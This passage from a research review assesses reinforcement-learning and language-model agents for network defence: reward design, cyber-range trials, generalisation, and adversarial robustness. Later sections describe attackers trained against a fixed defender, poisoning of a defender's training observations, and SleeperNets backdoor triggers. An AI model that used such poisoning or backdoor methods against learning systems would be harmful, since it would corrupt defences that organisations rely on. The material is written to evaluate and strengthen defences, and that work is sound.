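The researchers tested the programme's field assistant, VIRA, on a real network. They trained it in an abstract simulation, then connected it to a physical test rig with sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. A real attack installed a hidden control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess passwords. VIRA responded at machine speed by blocking specific connections from the infected machines rather than shutting the machines off, and the researchers judged its response suitable at all three stages. This shows that a trained policy can work with real alerts and controls. The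 test didn't measure a success rate, which would require many attacks and a comparison with a playbook on the same equipment.

Both projects that trained attackers did so to address the weakness of fixed attack scripts. In one, populations of attackers and defenders trained against each other, as in the population methods proposed for KataGo. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 80 plausible networks and set 20 aside for testing. Defenders trained on 20 networks did better on the test networks than those trained on one or five. The other project, Odin, began after defenders had overfitted to hard-coded attackers. Its researchers worked with a telecom company's security teams to define attackers that value speed, stealth or low effort, then trained an attacker with PPO on a network of ten nodes. They planned to train defenders against it but had not yet done so.

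The programme's trained defenders had protected networks of about 20 nodes at most. Real networks often have hundreds or thousands.

### How the reward shapes the defender

CAGE 2's penalties give different kinds of harm different weights. The defender loses 1 point for each Restore and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the factory. It loses 0.1 points for each step that the attacker has root access to a user computer, so restoring that computer improves the defender's score only if the attacker would otherwise keep it for more than ten steps or use it to reach something more valuable. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue that such relative weights can be arbitrary and can lead agents to poor strategies.

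They compared this kind of dense reward, which gives feedback on many states and actions, with sparse rewards that depend only on the main goal. Their "sparse positive" reward for CAGE 2 gives 1 point for each step when the attacker is still in the user subnet and has compromised nothing. The "sparse negative" reward deducts 1 point whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server.

Comparing agents trained with different rewards requires a common measure. Bates and colleagues count compromised hosts during each step and at its end, and use the higher number. This count includes intrusions that the defender clears within the same step, which ordinary scores can miss. In the five-step episode, for example, if the defender had used Remove in step 3, the reward would not have reflected the attacker's brief access to the server.

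They trained 25 PPO agents with each reward in MiniCAGE and tested them against B-line. The values in the table are averages for 100-step episodes, except for the first row, which is an average per step.

| | Standard reward | Sparse positive | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts per step | 1.41 | 1.29 | 2.77 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 4.93 |
| Root access to the operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 | 11.55 |
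| Root access to enterprise hosts | 21.80 | 1.31 | 2.25 |
| Root access to user computers | 4.20 | 20.64 | 1.07 |
| Restores | 85.6 | 66.3 | 28.6 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward repeatedly restored user computers, which kept the attacker there, where it could do the least harm. Agents trained with the standard reward mostly restored enterprise hosts, after the attacker had moved further into the network. The sparse negative reward did badly, partly because it gives less feedback as the defender improves and disruptions become rare.

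The standard reward may look worse here than it is. Agents trained with it restored a host about 86 times per episode, which lost them about 86 points under that reward. The single PPO policy in the CAGE 2 competition lost only 17 points in total against the same attacker over the same number of steps. Bates and colleagues did not tune the default training settings, so their agents probably learned poorly from the standard reward. The result shows that the sparse positive reward is easier to learn from, but it does not show that the best policy under the standard reward is bad.

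Experiments in a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, give better evidence that sparse rewards make training more reliable. On a network of 50 nodes where the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents with the sparse positive reward found the best possible policy, and none of the 50 agents with dense rewards did. But that policy was to restore a node at every step, which works because the reward includes no penalty for restoring. On a real network, this policy would keep taking machines out of service.

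Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default. This seems a reasonable way to avoid arbitrary weights in the reward, provided the goal includes keeping the network usable. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents also allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server as the standard agents did, and a factory owner might prefer the standard agents for that reason alone.

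### Rewards written by a language model

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), also at PNNL, had Claude Sonnet 4 choose the reward values. Their simulated network has 15 hosts, and the defender can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The researchers gave Claude a description of the simulator and the existing expert-written reward table, and asked it to make the defender more proactive.

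The experts' table gives −20 points for placing a decoy and 0 for waiting. Claude's first version gives +20 for a decoy and −5 for waiting. After the researchers asked for decoys to keep some penalty, Claude's second version gives −5 for either action. Claude also changed the values of the attacker's actions to represent a "stealthy" and an "aggressive" attacker.

The researchers used PPO to train a defender with each combination, then ran 50 test episodes per defender. The table shows the number of steps the attacker needed, at least, to first do damage in all but the fastest 5% of episodes, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

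| Attacker values used | Experts' reward | Claude, first version | Claude, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that a defender should switch policies according to the kind of attacker it faces, because the attacker follows the same script in all three rows of the table. The rows differ only in the values used to calculate the defender's reward. So the table compares nine ways of training against one attacker, and the best was Claude's second version with the stealthy values. Even that ranking is uncertain, since 5% of 50 episodes is two or three.

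The first version rewarded the defender for placing decoys, whether or not they delayed anyone, and was never the best in its row. The risk of rewarding an action instead of its result is that the agent may simply take that action more often.

### Language models as defenders

A language model can also choose the defensive actions itself. *COHORT* (2026) points out that such agents can explain their decisions and apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar network, whereas reinforcement learning policies are opaque and hard to transfer. It also cites a 2023 study of attacking agents, in which language models with no training for the NetSecGame simulator matched or beat reinforcement learning agents trained for it.

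*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for defence. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on cybersecurity text but not in the simulator, beat a baseline reinforcement learning agent in a modified version of CAGE 2. The researchers also tried the approach on networks of 4 to 12 hosts.

How impressive this result is depends on the baseline, since single PPO policies in the original competition lost between 17 and 54 points against B-line. A comparison with the best hierarchical and ensemble defenders would be more informative. But 8 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026, so larger models could probably do better.

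The two approaches can also work together. The same paper uses distillation to train a small policy to imitate the language model's choices. The small policy needs much less compute at every step, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

### Use on working networks

Some recent tests are more realistic. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tests defenders in a cyber range, a network of virtual machines with an automated attacker and simulated users. The defenders had to keep the attacker out of the hosts without causing too much downtime, on networks of different shapes and sizes. Policies trained with relational reinforcement learning, which can handle a different number of machines without retraining, did better overall than a heuristic defender and came closest to human operators' performance.

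In November 2026, Rice and colleagues wrote that they knew of no defender in production use that had learned its response policy by reinforcement learning. Where organisations let software respond to an intrusion without human approval, it generally follows a playbook that a person wrote.

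## How well network defence agents hold up outside their training

Published scores for a defence agent usually come from the simulator it was trained in, often with the same scripted attackers. Conditions on a real network would differ in at least three ways. The intruder might use a strategy that was absent from the agent's training. The network would have different machines, noisier alerts and commands that sometimes fail. And an intruder who knew that an agent was guarding the network might study the agent and exploit its mistakes.

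New attacker strategies, new environments and attackers who target the agent each need a separate test. The first two test generalisation, and only the third tests worst-case robustness. A defender that handles every script in CAGE 2 could still fail on a network with more false alerts, or against an attacker who had practised against it.

### Common faults in 66 papers

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues examined how well published research supports its claims. They searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore and the ACM's library in 2025, found 1,603 papers, and kept the 363 that had appeared in highly ranked venues or averaged more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem as their main contribution. The selection left out multi-agent systems, such as the teams in CAGE 4.

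The researchers drew up a list of 11 faults from the first 37 papers. Two reviewers then independently rated each fault as present, partly present or absent in every paper. They agreed on 81.5% of the ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

| Fault | Papers with the fault | Papers with part of it | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't show that training had converged on a stable policy | 28 | 19 | 71.2% |
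| Leaves out training settings | 21 | 24 | 68.2% |
| Neglects variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Ignores information hidden from the agent | 20 | 20 | 60.6% |
| Doesn't fully specify the decision process | 4 | 35 | 59.1% |
| Ignores change, such as attackers who adapt | 23 | 13 | 54.5% |
| Doesn't show that learning caused the gains | 15 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Doesn't justify using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 43.9% |
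| Uses an oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% |
| Uses a decision process that doesn't fit the task | 17 | 6 | 34.8% |
| Makes assumptions that real systems can't meet | 10 | 9 | 28.8% |

Every paper had at least two faults. The average was 5.8 counting partial faults as whole ones, and about 3.0 excluding them, which is still high for a selection of prominent papers. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, so the percentages describe security research in general.

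An experiment in MiniCAGE shows why it matters whether training has converged and how much results vary between runs. McFadden and colleagues trained 20 agents with PPO's default settings and 20 with each of three variants that changed one setting. After 2.5 million steps, two of the four groups had levelled off and two were still improving. CAGE defenders often train for only 500,000 steps. At that point, a lucky run would have made the altered learning rate look like the second-best choice, although the average for that setting was lower.

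### An unfamiliar attack strategy

The researchers also trained MiniCAGE defenders against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two scripts. They then tested every defender against each script, with zero as the best possible score.

| Attacker in training | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
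| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained only against the B-line attacker lost more than five times as many points against the Meander attacker as it did against B-line. A defender trained against both attackers lost 79.2 points against Meander, compared with 104.1 for the B-line specialist. It also lost half as many points against B-line as the Meander specialist did. But each specialist did better than the mixed defender against the attacker it had trained on.

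*SoK* concludes that mixed training outperforms training on one attacker. The evidence is weak when the test is also a mixture, because the scores of −60.2 and −61.4 are almost the same and their confidence intervals overlap widely. Mixed training clearly improves the worst-case score over training on B-line alone, but not over training on Meander alone, where the worst scores are −79.2 and −79.0.

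Mixed training may also reduce performance less than these figures suggest. A single PPO policy in the original CAGE 2 competition scored about −17 against B-line and −23 against Meander, so one policy can handle both. The simulators differ, but the MiniCAGE agents probably hadn't learned to handle Meander well, since even the one trained specifically against Meander scored −61.0.

Choosing between specialists avoids the compromise only for known attackers. A controller that identifies Meander from its first few scans still has no specialist for a new kind of attacker.

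### A changed environment

A change can be much smaller than a new network. In another MiniCAGE experiment, the researchers changed only who moves first in each step.

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

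The five-step CAGE 2 episode suggests why the defender trained to move first did so badly when the order flipped. In step 4, the attacker gained root access just before the defender tried Remove, so Remove failed. It would have worked if the defender had moved first. An agent trained to move first can learn to rely on Remove, while one trained to move second has to learn responses that work in either order, such as decoys and Restore.

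Randomising the order of moves in training recovered most of the lost score, raising it from −72.7 to −28.4 when the attacker moved first, but lowered the score by 2.7 points when the defender moved first. For this kind of change, training only on the harder case, with the attacker always first, worked better than training on a mixture, with a worst score of −21.0.

Attackers and defenders on real networks don't take turns. Hicks and colleagues advise simulator designers to avoid turns where possible and otherwise to test how much the trained policy depends on them.

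Defence agents also struggle when the network's layout changes. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) warn in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* that agents trained on a fixed network overfit to its layout. Graph-based policies help. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that KEEP, a graph-based CAGE 4 defender, beat leading reinforcement learning agents by a wide margin in many altered environments. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), copies of a single trained agent defended network segments of different sizes better than ordinary PPO did.

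A test environment can also be too easy to reveal a weakness. In *SoK*, an agent that looks for database-injection flaws in websites found 88.5% of them on sites that didn't filter their input, but only 41.1% on sites that did. A second agent, trained only on unfiltered sites, found 88.7% on unfiltered sites and 29.8% on filtered ones, so testing on unfiltered sites alone would have missed the difference between the two agents.

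### From a simulator to 37 virtual machines

Nyberg and colleagues tested simulator-trained defenders on a cyber range with 37 virtual machines. The automated attacker had two hours per episode. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. It received a penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine it disabled itself.

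One version of the attacker headed for a payroll server, and the other explored more widely. The table gives average costs with simulated users active, so lower is better. The heuristic defender responds to every alert, like a simple playbook.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Heuristic | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Reinforcement learning, no alert errors in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
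| Reinforcement learning, with alert errors in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Reinforcement learning beat the heuristic only when the training simulator included false and missed alerts. Without them, the trained agent was the worst defender in the table. It stopped the attacker well but kept disabling machines in response to harmless activity. The simulated false-alert rate was still too low, at 1% for each type of attack step, compared with 3.3% on the range when users were active.

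Against the direct attacker, doing nothing cost less than using any automated defender, because that attacker took over few valuable machines. About 70% of the better agent's cost came from its own defensive actions. With users present, that agent would beat doing nothing only if compromised machines cost about 3.4 times as much relative to downtime, as they might for an organisation with very sensitive data.

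The human operators' advantage came mainly from ignoring false alerts. Only five people took part, three against the direct attacker and two against the exploring one, so their averages are rough. Against the exploring attacker, they beat the best agent by a large margin, but that agent's results also varied widely between episodes.

### An attacker trained against one defender

None of these tests used an attacker trained against the defender. In a master's thesis, *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) trained one in CAGE 2. The attacker could use only the simulator's ordinary intrusion actions and had no information about the defender's weights.

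An attacker that started from scratch against a strong defender had trouble learning which actions were valid. Meijer therefore first trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only watched, then for 2 million more against the frozen target defender. In early versions, the two sides often got stuck in a loop where the attacker compromised a machine and the defender restored it. Larger rewards for reaching and disrupting the operational server stopped this.

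Each attacker then played 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against the same defender.

| Attacker | Defender's score | Episodes with root access to the operational server | Episodes with the server disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 40.6% |

With 150 steps per episode, the trained attacker disrupted the server 50.6% of the time, even though the defender had looked almost perfect against both scripted attackers.

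The attacker succeeded partly by diverting the defender. When it already held an enterprise server, it sometimes attacked a user computer again. The defender responded there, which gave the attacker another step on the server. Like the contorted blocker that made the runner fall over, the attacker used legal moves to provoke a harmful response. But it also found routes to the operational server that the scripts never use, and these might work against other defenders too. The scores don't separate these two causes, but running the same attacker against a separately trained defender would help.

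Training the defender against this attacker might only expose another weakness, as it did with KataGo. The double-oracle algorithm tries to prevent endless cycling by keeping every earlier policy:

1. Each side has a set of policies, and the program calculates an equilibrium mixture of them.
2. Each side trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the opponent's mixture.
3. The program adds the new policies to the sets and recalculates. It stops when neither side can improve.

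In rock-paper-scissors, if both sides start with rock, they add paper and then scissors. Each side then plays each move a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture.

The algorithm reaches an equilibrium if every new policy is an exact best response. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) notes that finding an exact best response is intractable in a large network game, so its method, DOAR, approximates each response with reinforcement learning. DOAR is therefore not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because training may miss an attack that works.

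Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, use the same approach to evaluate defenders. They let several learning algorithms supply responses, which reduces reliance on any one, and adjust the rewards to speed up the compute-heavy training. This is a much better test than a fixed script, but it still covers only the actions the simulator offers.

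### Corrupted training and false alerts

An attacker can also interfere with what the defender learns. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) tested this on an emulated network of 100 nodes. The defender could isolate or reconnect a node, move the critical server, or wait. It aimed to protect the server while keeping as many nodes as possible connected to it.

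The attacker knew about only a third or half of the nodes and had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a substitute model on the part of the network it could see. While the defender was learning, the attacker made a few infected nodes look clean and a few clean ones look infected. It chose the false readings that most reduced the substitute's estimate of the best action's value.

In the strongest version, the attacker could falsify up to four readings per step, drawn from ten nodes. Defenders trained on the falsified data lost the critical server in almost every run. Without poisoning, the best policy saved the server and kept 82 of the 100 nodes. The attack also worked when the defender used a different learning algorithm from the attacker's substitute model, so keeping the algorithm secret offers little protection.

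Han and colleagues' inversion defence tries to undo the false readings. Suppose the defender's network assigns a value of 0.8 to isolating a node, and a false "clean" report about a neighbouring node lowers this to 0.3. The defence switches each node's reported status in turn, finds which switches raise the value most, and trains on the corrected reading. The defender doesn't need to know which nodes the attacker can see, and the defence still helped when the assumed number of false readings was wrong.

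The defence cut the share of runs that lost the server to under 30% on average. Without an attack, the defender usually still learned the best policy or one that saved one node fewer. But checking every node made training much slower. The method also starts from the action that the defender's model ranks highest given the falsified reading, so if the attack has already changed that ranking, the correction could reinforce the wrong action. The experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence, and they assumed that the defender could see the whole network.

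A poisoned agent can perform well in ordinary tests. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes backdoor attacks, in which the agent learns its normal task almost perfectly but misbehaves when it observes a trigger. The paper's attack was effective with less than 0.05% of the training data poisoned. The experiments were on reinforcement learning in general, but the risk would apply to a network defence agent if an outsider could alter its training records.

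An attacker may falsify the live observations an agent receives after training. Hicks and colleagues mention FARLAND, an early training environment that included such an attacker.

An intruder may be able to provoke harmful responses from defenders without tampering with the alert system. In Nyberg and colleagues' trial, the exploring attacker scanned user machines that it couldn't take over, which set off alerts and led defenders to block connections, to their detriment. That attacker wasn't trying to provoke a response, and deliberate false alarms could do far more harm.

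### From a simulated score to a protected network

The argument that a good simulated defender will protect a real network has five premises:

- A high score means that the defender protects what the organisation values.
- The simulator has the same information, controls and timing as the real network, in all the ways that matter.
- The policy works on networks and against attackers outside its training.
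- It still works when an attacker targets it.
- It does better than the alternatives, after counting the disruption it causes.

Scores can miss important harm. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, a PPO agent earned the highest CAGE reward by protecting the operational server. But when the attacker chose other critical hosts at random, resilience fell about as far as it did with an agent that only monitored the network. The paper proposes adding rewards for protecting those hosts, or switching between policies as the situation changes. Hicks and colleagues recommend also measuring outcomes that aren't part of the reward, such as which hosts the attacker reached. Someone still has to decide how much downtime to accept to protect a file, but separate measurements make that choice visible.

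Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences in machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap covers how the designer turns the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Emulated networks, which run real software on virtual machines, can narrow the virtualisation gap, but they don't help if the agent's observations include a list of compromised hosts that no monitoring tool could provide.

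Nyberg and colleagues ran into both kinds of problem. Their first command for isolating a machine also cut off its alerts, so the defender could not monitor it. Some commands never ran because a queue was full. Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. The British programme also moved an agent from a simulator to a real system, but only after considerable engineering. These cases suggest that developers can fix many mismatches but have to run the agent on real software to find them.

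Researchers usually prepare agents for unfamiliar conditions by adding variety to their training. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator behind Nyberg and colleagues' agents, varies the network's shape and size and the attacker's strategy and point of entry. Variety clearly helps, but it covers only the conditions designers thought to vary. They can easily overlook an important one, such as turn order, which caused failures when it changed.

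Training a defence agent against attackers that learn works better against targeted attacks than adding scripted attackers, but as with KataGo, the trained agent needs testing against new attackers.

Against one attacker on the cyber range, even the best agent did worse than no defence. There is still a fair argument for automated defence, since people can't watch every network all night and software can act in seconds. On one network, alerts were checked only every 30 seconds, so speed had little chance to matter. But speed helps only if the agent's decisions are good enough, because a fast response to a false alert also causes harm quickly.

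### What a convincing trial would measure

A trial should report how long the attacker controlled each important machine, what it stole or disrupted, and how much work users lost because of the defence. Reporting these figures separately lets each organisation weigh them by its own priorities. The trial should also compare the agent with a playbook, human operators and no defence, giving each defender the same information and controls where possible.

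Researchers also need to test the attacker without a defender. In several of Nyberg and colleagues' early rounds, a fault left the attacker ineffective, and the team mistook this for successful defence. They noticed the fault only when they compared their agents with one that did nothing.

Testers should change one thing at a time to learn what a defender can handle. *ARENA* (2026) proposes varying the environment while keeping the attack's aim fixed, which shows whether the defence transfers. Separate tests can keep the network fixed and introduce unfamiliar attackers. Testers should then freeze the defender's policy and train several new attackers against it within a stated budget, allowing them to provoke false alerts. The most important result is the damage done by the most effective attacker.

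One trained policy isn't enough to judge a method. *SoK* recommends at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. The number of attacks used in testing also matters. If a defender loses no critical server in 30 independent episodes, the true loss rate could still be nearly 10%, even against the same attacker. Episodes also need to be long enough to test the defender against patient intruders. Hicks and colleagues point out that some stay inside a network for months or years before they act, far longer than a two-hour trial.
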